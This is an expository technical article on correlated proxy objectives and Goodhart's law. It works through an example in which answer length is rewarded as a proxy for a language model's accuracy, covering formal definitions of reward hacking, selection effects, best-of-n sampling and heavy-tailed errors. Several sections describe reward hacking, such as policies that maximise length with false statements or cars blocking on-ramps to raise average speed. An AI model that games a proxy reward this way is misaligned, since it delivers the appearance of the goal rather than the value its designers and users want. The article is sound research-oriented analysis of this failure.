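# Correlated proxies: when a proxy objective rewards a different feature from the true objective

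## What a correlated proxy is

A correlated proxy is an objective that rewards a feature with no value of its own because that feature tends to occur alongside a valuable one. People use such proxies when the valuable feature is hard to measure and the correlated one is easy to measure. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have all studied what happens when an optimiser pursues the rewarded feature, which may or may not produce the valuable one as well.

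Suppose a designer wants a language model to answer factual questions accurately. An expert needs time to check each answer, but a program can count its words instantly. The designer notices that among the model's ordinary answers, longer ones tend to be more accurate, and so decides to reward length. Let x be an answer's accuracy and y its length, and suppose the two have a correlation of 0.6 (an illustrative figure, not an experimental result).

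Accuracy and length are *features*, meaning measurable aspects of an outcome. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, here a function of x alone. The *proxy objective* is what the optimiser maximises, here a function of y alone.

### What a correlation of 0.6 means

Word counts and accuracy scores have different units, so we first standardise each by subtracting its average over all ordinary answers and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average. An answer with y = 2 is two standard deviations longer than average. The *correlation coefficient* is the average, over answers, of the product of the two standardised values. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when above-average length mostly goes with above-average accuracy.

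A coarse version of the example makes the arithmetic visible. Let every answer be either long (y = 1) or short (y = −1), and either accurate (x = 1) or inaccurate (x = −1), in these proportions:

| | Accurate (x = 1) | Inaccurate (x = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Long (y = 1) | 40% | 10% |
| Short (y = −1) | 10% | 40% |

Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their correlation is the average of the product xy. That product is 1 for 80% of answers and −1 for the other 20%, so the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

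The designer cares about a slightly different quantity, the *conditional expectation* of accuracy given length, written E[x | y], which is the average accuracy among answers of a particular length. Four in five long answers are accurate, so their average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average for an answer picked at random is 0, and this difference is the only reason to reward length.

When length varies by degrees, the coefficient determines only the best straight-line prediction of accuracy, which is 0.6y. If the two features jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected accuracy at each length lies exactly on that line. An answer with y = 2 then has an expected accuracy of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so about 7 in 100 such answers are still less accurate than average. Under some other distributions with the same coefficient, expected accuracy levels off or even falls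 among the longest answers.

The percentages in the table are a *probability measure*, an assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes. If every cell were 25%, the correlation would be zero, although the four kinds of answer would be the same. So the claim that length correlates with accuracy is incomplete unless it specifies which answers it covers and how often each occurs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) therefore puts a probability distribution over the options before defining any correlation. The distribution can be quite elaborate, and one of its examples covers the neural networks produced by about 100,000 training steps from a random start.

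### Three ways to depart from the true objective

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) distinguishes rewarding a different feature from two other ways a proxy can go wrong. One is the *subset proxy*, which rewards some of the features that matter and omits the rest, typically because they are hard to measure. For example, if the designer valued clarity, w, as well as accuracy, x, the true objective would be x + w, and a proxy equal to x would be a subset proxy.

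A proxy can also include every relevant feature but combine them with a simpler formula. Let the true objective be αx + βw, where the weights α and β express how much each feature matters. A designer who doesn't know the weights may use the plain sum x + w. If α = 3 and β = 1, an accurate answer with x = 1 and w = 0 has a true value of 3, and a clear answer with x = 0 and w = 2 has a true value of 2. The plain sum scores them 1 and 2, so it ranks the clear answer higher.

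With a correlated proxy the true objective is x and the proxy objective is y. The two have no feature in common, and the designer's only ground for using y is a belief that it correlates with x. Neth concentrates on subset proxies and deals with this case briefly in an appendix, noting that a full treatment needs a probability measure. (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the term more widely, to any proxy that correlates positively with the true reward under some baseline behaviour, so that many subset proxies count as well.)

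We can distinguish a correlated proxy from other proxies by raising the rewarded feature of an answer by one unit, holding everything else fixed, and checking how the true objective changes. If the proxy is x and the true objective is x + w, the true objective rises by one unit, because accuracy has value in itself. If the proxy is the sum x + w, the true objective rises by α or β. With a correlated proxy, where the proxy is y and the true objective is x, the true objective does not change. For example, making an answer longer without changing its accuracy leaves its value unchanged.

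The justification for a subset proxy is therefore partly independent of statistics. More accuracy is better, other things equal, in any population of answers, although optimising for it may reduce clarity. The justification for a correlated proxy depends entirely on statistics. Rewarding length is justified only to the extent that E[x | y] rises with y among the answers that the optimiser will choose from or produce.

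Subset proxies can also be unsafe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected return can never reduce the expected true return. They show that proxies that leave out some terms, or blur fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes, usually don't meet this condition. Subset and correlated proxies differ in where their value comes from, and a poor subset proxy may well do more harm than a good correlated one.

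The classification is not always obvious in practice, because it depends on what the true objective contains. Neth treats step count as one of the factors on which health depends, which makes it a subset proxy. Someone who thinks that health is the condition of the heart and lungs, and that walking is merely something healthy people do more of, would call it a correlated proxy. Citation counts, another of Neth's examples, look like a clearer case of a correlated proxy, because having more citations hardly makes a paper better research, even if the two often go together. Length would also change category for a reader who enjoyed detail for its own sake, which the designer in the running example does not.

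### The same situation as "true value plus error"

Much of the mathematical literature describes proxies differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure that someone maximises, and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. This suggests that M is an inaccurate measurement of the right quantity, whereas a word counter counts words accurately but word count is not the true goal. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, with M in the role of feature y.

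To see this, assume with El-Mhamdi and Hoang that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and let ε be the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. The correlation between measure and goal is then

ρ = 1 / √(1 + ε²), or equivalently ε = √(1/ρ² − 1).

At ρ = 0.6 the ratio ε is 4/3, so the error varies a third more than the thing it obscures. Now let accuracy x be the goal, and write the error as (4/3)z, where z is a standardised quantity independent of x. The measure is x + (4/3)z, and its standard deviation is √(1 + 16/9) = 5/3. Dividing by 5/3 to standardise it gives

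y = 0.6x + 0.8z.

This is the length feature again. The term z covers everything that makes answers longer or shorter for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as repetition, courtesies and long-winded questions. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which answer scores highest, so maximising the noisy measure selects the same answers as maximising standardised length.

Any M and G satisfy M = G + ξ, because ξ is defined as the difference between them. The substantive assumption is that G and ξ are independent. This is doubtful for length, because padding might vary more among inaccurate answers than among accurate ones, in which case z depends on x even if their correlation is zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drop independence in a worst-case analysis, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) keeps their three quantities but does not assume independence.

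The equation y = 0.6x + 0.8z also doesn't show that accuracy causes length, or that making answers more accurate would make them longer. The equation x = 0.6y + 0.8v, with v uncorrelated with y, fits the same correlation equally well. The correlation could also arise because easy access to good source material makes answers both longer and more accurate.

### Four kinds of pressure on a correlation

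The best-known warning about such correlations comes from monetary policy. In a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in July 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the sentence word for word. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later rephrasing. Goodhart's wording fits correlated proxies more closely because it is about statistical regularities.

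A correlation can be real and still stop holding when a policy relies on it. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) imagines a government that notices a correlation between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so births would probably carry on much as before. The correlation depended on customs that the policy gave people a reason to change.

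"Pressure", however, covers several operations that affect the correlation differently. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the resulting failures into types. One can also sort them by what the optimiser does. This matters in the running example because what happens to accuracy when length rises by two standard deviations depends on how the optimiser increased the length.

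Sometimes the optimiser only *selects among existing cases*. For example, someone has the model write a hundred answers and keeps the longest. This doesn't change any of the answers, so the conditional expectation applies directly, and under the normal distribution an answer chosen at y = 2 has an expected accuracy of 1.2. How far this holds at the extremes is an open question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study it by keeping only, say, the top 1% of cases by the measure and asking whether the measure and the goal still correlate among them.

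It may instead *reallocate limited resources*. Suppose the model has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, which it divides between writing text and checking facts. Writing more then leaves less computation for checking, so accuracy can fall as length rises. Length and accuracy can still be positively correlated in the ordinary answers if the amount of computation varied between questions and a larger amount allowed both more text and more checking. Neth's analysis starts from a model of this kind, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which limited resources force trade-offs between features.

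A third possibility is to *intervene on the proxy*, or change y directly. For example, a script that adds three paragraphs of restatement to a finished answer makes it longer but no more accurate. Hennessy and Goodhart model a similar case in economics. A statistician fits a prediction formula to historical data that nobody has manipulated, then publishes it. People whom the formula will score then change their measured characteristics, at some cost to themselves. This improves their predicted outcomes but leaves their actual outcomes the same, because those still depend on their true characteristics.

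Finally, the optimiser may *train a policy*. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a question and the actions make up an answer. Training on length may shift the probabilities towards the long, careful answers that the model already gave sometimes, in which case the effect resembles selection. It may also produce many answers of a kind that hardly ever occurred before, such as endless repetition, and the original 0.6 carries almost no information about those answers.

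The designer could recompute the correlation during training. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* recommends this as "only a first check", to be followed by examining the goal itself. Calculating the correlation removes each variable's average, so a uniform drop in accuracy doesn't affect it. If training made every answer less accurate by the same amount, length and accuracy would still correlate at exactly 0.6.

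## The probability measure behind the correlation

The correlation between two features depends on the probability measure over answers, so changing the measure can reverse the correlation's sign even if each answer's length and accuracy stay the same.

Suppose a model can give only three kinds of answer. In this example y and x are on arbitrary scales, not in standard deviations.

| Kind of answer | Length y | Accuracy x | Probability |
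|---|---|---|---|
| Short and uninformative | 0 | 0 | 49.95% |
| Longer and sound | 1 | 1 | 49.95% |
| Very long and badly wrong | 5 | −5 | 0.1% |

The averages are 0.5045 for y and 0.4945 for x. The average of xy is 0.4745, and subtracting the product of the two averages gives a covariance of 0.225. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations, 0.520 and 0.529, gives a correlation of about 0.82, well above the 0.6 of the running example. But an optimiser that maximises y chooses the third kind of answer every time, so accuracy drops from an average of 0.49 to −5, whereas the best straight-line prediction of x at y = 5 would have been about 4.2.

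The correlation depends on how often the very long answers occur. If the remaining probability is split equally between the other two kinds, the correlation is exactly 1 when the very long answers never occur, almost zero when they occur 1% of the time, and −0.33 at 2%. Maximising y leads to −5 in all these cases, provided the optimiser can produce the very long answers.

### Five measures in use

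Writers on proxies assign probabilities to quite different things, so a "correlation" in one paper may say nothing about a correlation in another.

The probability measure Neth has in mind is a credence, a person's degrees of belief about which state of the world obtains. His main model contains no uncertainty. An optimiser moves between states, and the model assigns no probabilities to them. With true utility x and proxy utility y, the model can represent two different features, but it would need a probability measure to represent the belief that they go together.

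His appendix does sketch one way to include uncertainty, by letting each coordinate of a state stand for the expected value of a feature. This doesn't help with a correlated proxy, because expected values don't show how features vary together. In the earlier four-cell table of long and short answers, expected length and expected accuracy are both zero, and they would still be zero if every cell held 25%.

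A credence can cover situations that nobody has observed, including what an optimiser might do. A designer can believe that long answers are usually accurate and also that long answers from a length-maximising model would not be. Neth warns that features may correlate "under your prior" and stop correlating under optimisation pressure. A designer who holds only the first belief is vulnerable to this. The drawback is that people's credences differ, so the same proxy may correlate with the goal for one designer and not for another.

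Laidlaw and colleagues use behaviour instead of belief. They choose a reference policy, which they call the base policy, and ask how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. At each time step t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The *occupancy measure* of a policy π is

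μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise, so the sum is a discounted count of visits. E_π averages that count over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The factor (1 − γ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent spends its first step in one state and every later step in another. With γ = 0.9 the two states have occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9, and with γ = 0.5 they have 0.5 each. The discount factor can therefore change a correlation even when the agent's behaviour stays the same.

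A policy's return, normalised by the same factor, is its average reward under this measure: J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) R(s, a). So the reference policy's distribution determines both the correlation and the policy's return on the true objective.

For a language model, the measure becomes a distribution over the base model's outputs. Developers usually treat this kind of training as a single decision, with γ = 0: a prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes a response, and the episode ends. The occupancy of a prompt-response pair is the prompt's probability in the dataset times the model's probability of giving that response. A correlation over the model's outputs therefore also depends on the choice of prompts. A designer who finds a correlation of 0.6 on history questions has learned little about arithmetic questions, where the best answer may be one number.

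Others assign probabilities to entire trained models. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a training procedure with a random starting point defines a probability measure over a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting θ of the parameters gives one model, with a proxy score M(θ) and a true-goal score G(θ). In the running example, M(θ) could be the model's average answer length and G(θ) its average accuracy.

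This correlation is across models, and it can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each model. For example, longer answers might be more accurate within every model, while the models that write the most on average are the least accurate. Estimating the correlation would take many training runs, since each run supplies only one data point. The measure also depends on the training objective, the architecture and the stopping rule, so a developer who starts rewarding length changes the measure too. Maier and colleagues represent stronger optimisation by keeping only the models with the highest proxy scores, an operation the next section examines.

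In the last of the five approaches, the uncertainty is about what the designer wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model the true reward function r* as a random variable, because the agent does not know it, and the proxy r̂ as another. A single draw of r* assigns a value to every possible outcome. They measure association by the *mutual information* I(r*; r̂) instead of a correlation coefficient. This is the average number of bits of information the proxy provides about the true reward. If a designer conveys the proxy in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least that many bits.

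Mutual information detects every kind of statistical dependence, but it has no sign. A proxy equal to −r* provides as much information about r* as r* itself does. It can therefore show that a proxy is too uninformative to be safe, but not that a proxy is safe. Marklund and colleagues use it in the first way, and prove that if a fully capable agent optimises r̂ and still achieves a true reward of at least V, then

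I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ U).

p is an upper limit on the average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. U is the highest true reward one could expect from optimising an unrelated reward function, counting negative values as zero. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and U. With the illustrative values V = 0.5, U = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the proxy needs about 2,300 bits.

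The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent of each other and of what the agent can attain. Under this assumption, knowing how good a 300-word answer is wouldn't help predict the value of the same answer with one comma added. Human preferences have much more structure, so the number of bits required in practice could be far lower.

### Defining a proxy by a reference policy

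Laidlaw and colleagues introduced their measure to define reward hacking, and they wanted the definition to meet two requirements. First, it should distinguish reasonable proxies from reward functions that aren't plausible proxies at all. For example, optimising −R lowers the true reward R, but −R was never a plausible substitute for R. Second, the definition should specify how low the true reward must fall to count as hacking. Optimising a learned reward eventually makes a language model write nonsense, which is clearly hacking, but it is less clear whether merely mediocre output counts.

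The reference policy meets both requirements. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that people who write a reward function by hand usually imagine some typical behaviour and choose a reward that suits it. Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes.

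Their Definition 4.1 calls a reward function R̃ an *r-correlated proxy* for R, with respect to the base policy π_base, if r > 0 and

E_μ[ (R̃(s, a) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R(s, a) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ] = r.

- R̃(s, a) and R(s, a) are the proxy reward and the true reward for taking action a in state s.
- J(π_base, R̃) and J(π_base, R) are the averages of those rewards under the base policy.
- σ_R̃ and σ_R are their standard deviations under the base policy.
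- E_μ is the average over the base policy's occupancy measure.

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient with the measure made explicit. In the running example, s is a question, a is an answer, R is accuracy, R̃ is length, and r = 0.6.

Under Definition 4.2, *reward hacking* occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ has a lower true return than the base policy (J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)). The proxy is *hackable* if this inequality holds for at least one policy that maximises J(π, R̃). The proxy in the example with three kinds of answer is hackable, since r is 0.82 and the policy that maximises length has a true return of −5, against 0.49 for the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps. Cars on the highway then move freely and average speed rises, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

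The condition r > 0 excludes −R but little else, because a correlation of 0.01 would qualify. Definition 4.1 also deliberately sets no limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward where the base policy has zero occupancy, whereas some earlier work required the proxy to stay within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere. Where occupancy is small but positive, the limit is loose. If the very long answers in the example had x = −50 instead of −5, the correlation would fall to 0.03 and length would still count as a proxy. At x = −100 the correlation would be negative.

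A proxy is hackable if even one of the policies that maximise it is bad. If answers are limited to 500 words, a policy that always writes 500 words of false statements maximises length. Length is therefore hackable however high r is, and so are most proxies whose rewarded feature can vary separately from the valuable one. This does not show that training would arrive at such a policy.

The threshold also depends on the base policy. If the base model's average accuracy is 0, a trained model that reaches 0.1 has not hacked its reward, even if 0.9 was achievable. If the base model is excellent, a slight decline in accuracy counts as hacking.

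### What the coefficient leaves open

Rare outcomes can be disastrous and still have little effect on the coefficient. They are also easy to miss when estimating it. A designer who checks 100 random answers from the three-kind model has a 90% chance of seeing none of the very long ones, and would then calculate a correlation of exactly 1. With 1,000 answers the chance is still 37%. The coefficient also gives little information about the tails, the extreme values that an optimiser searches for.

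This problem can also occur when no outcome is rare. Suppose answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words are equally common and have accuracies of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 1. The correlation between length and accuracy is 0.36, but the longest answers have an accuracy of 1, below the average of 1.8, because accuracy rises with length only up to 300 words.

A correlation can also come from differences between questions, which the policy cannot change. Let half the questions concern well-documented topics and half concern obscure ones, and let the model give two answers to each kind equally often:

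| Topic | Length y | Accuracy x | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 2 | 3 | 25% |
| Well documented | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| Obscure | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Obscure | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Across all four rows the correlation is 0.6, the same as in the running example. It is positive because well-documented topics lead to answers that are both longer and more accurate. But for each kind of question, the longer answer is less accurate. A policy that maximises length chooses the second and fourth rows, and average accuracy falls from 1.5 to 1. The base model already gives all of these answers, and none is rare or extreme. A designer could discover that longer answers are less accurate by calculating the correlation separately for each question, which Definition 4.1 does not require.

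The measure also doesn't determine what causes what, so two models with the same joint distribution of length and accuracy could respond differently to an instruction to write more.

### Correlations do not chain

Designers often justify a proxy by chaining correlations. But even if accuracy correlates with readers' ratings, and ratings correlate with length, accuracy may not correlate with length.

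Let h be the rating, and standardise all three features. If the correlation between x and h is a, and the correlation between y and h is b, then

x = ah + √(1 − a²) · u and y = bh + √(1 − b²) · v,

where u and v are the standardised parts of accuracy and length that the rating does not linearly predict. Both are uncorrelated with h. Multiplying the two equations and taking the average gives

ρ_xy = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · ρ_uv.

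Since ρ_uv can be anything from −1 to 1, the correlation between accuracy and length must satisfy

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ ρ_xy ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = b = 0.7, the limits are 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 and 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. The correlation is at its lower limit when u = −v, so that answers more accurate than their ratings suggest are also shorter than their ratings suggest. This could happen if readers like both accuracy and detail but rarely notice errors in the detail.

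The inequality guarantees a positive correlation only if a² + b² > 1. If a and b are equal, each must therefore exceed about 0.71. If both are 0.9, the guaranteed correlation is at least 0.62. The guarantee also assumes that a and b are correlations under the same probability measure. If accuracy correlates with ratings among one company's customers, and ratings correlate with length among another's, the two correlations don't constrain the correlation between accuracy and length in either group.

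This matters when a proxy is itself a prediction of human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if, under the base policy, a learned reward's mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. An error of 30% of the variance thus guarantees a correlation of at least 0.7. This bound is loose, and the lowest correlation this error allows is √0.7, or about 0.84. But if the training data consist of ratings, low error shows only that the learned reward tracks ratings. If ratings correlate with accuracy at 0.7, a learned reward that correlates with ratings at 0.84 could have a correlation with accuracy as low as 0.19. If ratings correlate with accuracy at 0.5, it could be slightly negative.

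### A stricter standard: unhackability

A designer might prefer a condition that does not depend on any reference policy. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and an optimiser that stays within the set can never reduce the true return by increasing the proxy return.

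Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this happens only if one of the reward functions gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies identically. The proof relies on a policy's return being linear in its *visit counts*, which are its occupancy measure without the factor (1 − γ).

A small example shows why linearity is restrictive. Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, with lengths of 0, 1 and 3 and accuracies of 0, 2 and 3. Longer answers are always more accurate, so length ranks the answers correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average length of 1 and an average accuracy of 2. A policy that gives the shortest or the longest answer with equal probability averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second increases length and reduces accuracy, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues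 give a similar example, in which an agent can stay where it is or move randomly to one side or the other.

Each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because returns are linear, all the policies with a given proxy return lie on a flat surface, and so do all those with a given true return. If the two surfaces are not parallel, they cross, and between them is a region where the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower. Stochastic policies allow small steps in every direction that the environment permits, including into this region. The region is absent only if the surfaces are parallel and both returns increase in the same direction, which makes one return a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. In the three-answer example, accuracy would have to rise by the same amount for each additional unit of length.

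Skalse and colleagues show that restricting attention to policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. Restricting attention to a finite set of policies can help. If the model must always give the same one of the three answers, for example, there are only three policies, and length and accuracy rank them identically. More generally, for any true reward and any finite set that contains at least two policies with different visit counts, there is some unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all as equal. But a language model that samples its answers at random has infinitely many possible policies.

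The definition based on a reference policy does not provide this guarantee. An r-correlated proxy may reward terrible behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows, and changing the base policy may change how the definition classifies the same proxy. Definition 4.2 also compares only the base policy with the policies that maximise the proxy. Suppose the true return rises from 0.49 to 0.9 during training, then falls to 0.5 when the proxy reaches its maximum. If every policy that maximises the proxy has a true return of 0.5, the proxy is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because raising the proxy beyond the peak in true return lowered that return by 0.4.

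In exchange, the definition covers proxies that people use, such as average speed, and separates them from reward functions like −R. It also gives the designer a number, r, which Laidlaw and colleagues use to bound how much harm a given departure from the base policy can do.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may be too strict. It treats all disagreements alike, although those over policies the optimiser is unlikely to encounter are much less worrying. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank that behaviour low. They suggest weighting disagreements by how likely the optimiser is to encounter the policies involved. This would require a probability measure over policies, much like the one Maier and colleagues place on trained models.

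## Selecting cases with high proxy values

Selecting among the answers a model already gives changes only the probability of each answer. Answers whose proxy value y is at or below a threshold t now have probability zero, and the rest keep their relative frequencies. This is *conditioning* on y > t, and the average accuracy x of the remaining answers is E[x | y > t].

People who ask whether a correlation persists under selection may want to know whether length and accuracy still correlate among the selected answers, so that selecting further by length would help. Or they may want to know whether the selected answers are more accurate than answers in general, which is what the designer cares about. Either can be true when the other is false.

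### The top 1% at a correlation of 0.6

Suppose length y and accuracy x are standardised and jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. Then x = 0.6y + 0.8v, where v is standardised and independent of y. The longest 1% of answers are those with y above t = 2.326.

The average length of these answers is the average of y above t, which is λ = φ(t)/α, where φ is the normal density and α is the share of answers kept. The formula holds because the integral of yφ(y) from t upwards is φ(t). Here λ = 0.02665/0.01, or about 2.67. Selecting on y doesn't affect v, whose average stays at 0, so the average accuracy is 0.6 × 2.67, or 1.60 standard deviations above the mean.

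The correlation coefficient also depends on how much the selected answers vary. Integrating by parts shows that the average of y² above t is 1 + tλ, so the variance of y among the selected answers is

s² = 1 + tλ − λ² = 0.097.

The covariance of x and y is now 0.6 × 0.097 = 0.058, and the variance of x is 0.36 × 0.097 + 0.64 = 0.675. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, 0.31 and 0.82, gives a coefficient of 0.23. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

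| Answers kept | Mean accuracy | Correlation among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.60 |
| Longest 10% | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| Longest 1% | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Longest 0.1% | 2.02 | 0.19 |
| Longest one in a million | 2.97 | 0.14 |

Statisticians call the fall in the last column *range restriction*. An extra unit of length still goes with 0.6 more units of accuracy, but the selected answers are all about equally long, so length explains little of the remaining variation in accuracy. A designer who monitored only the correlation coefficient would think the proxy was failing, even though accuracy was improving at every step.

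El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the coefficient always tends to zero in the normal case with independent error, roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln(1/α)). The decline is so slow that, in the running example, the coefficient would still be about 0.10 among the longest trillionth of answers.

### Best-of-n sampling

In practice, designers use *best-of-n sampling* more often than a threshold. The model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy value. OpenAI describes this as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy, and reports that it can compete with reinforcement learning. In WebGPT, a system that browses the web to answer questions, taking the best of 64 answers outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning.

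The longest of 10 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the longest of 100 is 2.51 above it. Multiplying by 0.6 gives an expected accuracy of 0.92 for n = 10 and 1.50 for n = 100.

OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. To calculate it, let u be the fraction of ordinary answers that are shorter than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The longest of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. This is also the ratio of new to old probability. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under the new distribution, and since ln u then averages −1/n,

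KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The result is 1.40 nats (units of natural logarithm) for n = 10 and 3.62 nats for n = 100. Keeping any answer from the longest 1% gives a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and a slightly higher accuracy of 1.60. The formula assumes no two answers have equal length, and ties make the true divergence smaller.

Optimising hard with best-of-n sampling requires a great many answers, because the divergence grows only logarithmically with n. OpenAI notes that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers. In the running example, this would raise expected accuracy to about 2.6, only 1.1 more than with 100 answers.

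A designer can estimate the effect of different values of n from a single batch of answers. OpenAI's method considers every possible subset of size n and selects the answer with the highest proxy value in each. If the proxy is length and a batch contains N answers sorted from shortest to longest, the answer in position i is the longest in a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated accuracy is the average of the answers' accuracies, weighted by these fractions.

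An earlier example had five answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, with accuracies of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 1. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which give an expected accuracy of 2.1. The full sequence from n = 1 to n = 5 is 1.8, 2.1, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.0. Compared with picking one answer at random, choosing the longest of two raises expected accuracy and choosing the longest of four or five lowers it, even though the coefficient over the whole batch is positive. The method requires someone to check the accuracy of the answers, and a batch gives little information about answers longer than any it contains.

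### Why the tails come apart

Even when length and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, the longest answer is usually not the most accurate. The essay "Why the tails come apart", published under the name Thrasymachus, makes this point about correlated quantities in general. At a correlation of 0.6, about 39% of the longest tenth of answers are also among the most accurate tenth. The overlap falls to about 19% for the top 1% on each measure and 5% for the top 0.01%.

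*Tail dependence* is the limit of this overlap as the selected share shrinks to zero. Formally, it is the limit, as q approaches 1, of the probability that x exceeds its q-quantile given that y exceeds its own. The correlation among ordinary answers doesn't determine whether extreme values occur together. Jointly normal features have zero tail dependence at any correlation below 1, but two features with a correlation of 0.6 could have a tail dependence of one half if a single rare cause made answers both extremely long and extremely accurate.

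Selecting for length still raises accuracy when tail dependence is zero. Mean accuracy among the longest answers rises from 1.05 to about 2.4 as the overlap falls from 39% to 5%. Selecting by length is less efficient than selecting by accuracy, since the top 1% by length have a mean accuracy of 1.60, compared with 2.67 for the top 1% by accuracy.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) models the proxy as the true value plus an error, y = x + ξ, and explains why selecting answers with a very large y also tends to raise x when x and ξ are normally distributed. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. Extreme errors are therefore so rare that a very large y most likely comes from a moderately large x and a moderately large ξ.

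Now suppose that the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t². Of the values above 4, 64% are also above 5. A term that is already large has a good chance of being larger still, so a large total almost always comes from one extreme term and one ordinary one. If x and ξ have equally heavy tails, either is equally likely to be the extreme term, but if the tail of ξ is sufficiently heavier, the extreme term is almost always the error, ξ.

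### Three error distributions

A small example shows how much depends on the tail of the error. Let an answer's accuracy be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x + ξ, with ξ independent of x. An accurate answer passes the threshold t if ξ > t − 1, and an inaccurate one passes if ξ > t + 1. The mean accuracy of the answers that pass is therefore

[P(ξ > t − 1) − P(ξ > t + 1)] / [P(ξ > t − 1) + P(ξ > t + 1)].

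The table compares a power-law error with P(ξ > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1, an exponential error with P(ξ > t) = e⁻ᵗ, and a standard normal error.

| Threshold t | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.997 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.76 | almost 1 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.76 | almost 1 |

To pass the threshold t, an inaccurate answer always needs two more units of error than an accurate one. With normal error, inaccurate answers become ever less likely to pass relative to accurate ones as t rises, so they disappear from the selection. With exponential error, the extra two units always divide the probability of passing by e², so the mix of accurate and inaccurate answers stays the same beyond t = 1. With power-law error, the ratio of the two probabilities approaches 1 as t rises. At t = 101, an accurate answer needs an error above 100 and an inaccurate one needs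 an error above 102, which is almost as likely, so passing is hardly any evidence of accuracy.

In the power-law column, mean accuracy rises from 0 to 0.8 at t = 2, where the designer keeps about 56% of answers, and then declines. A designer who tested mild selection would see a large improvement.

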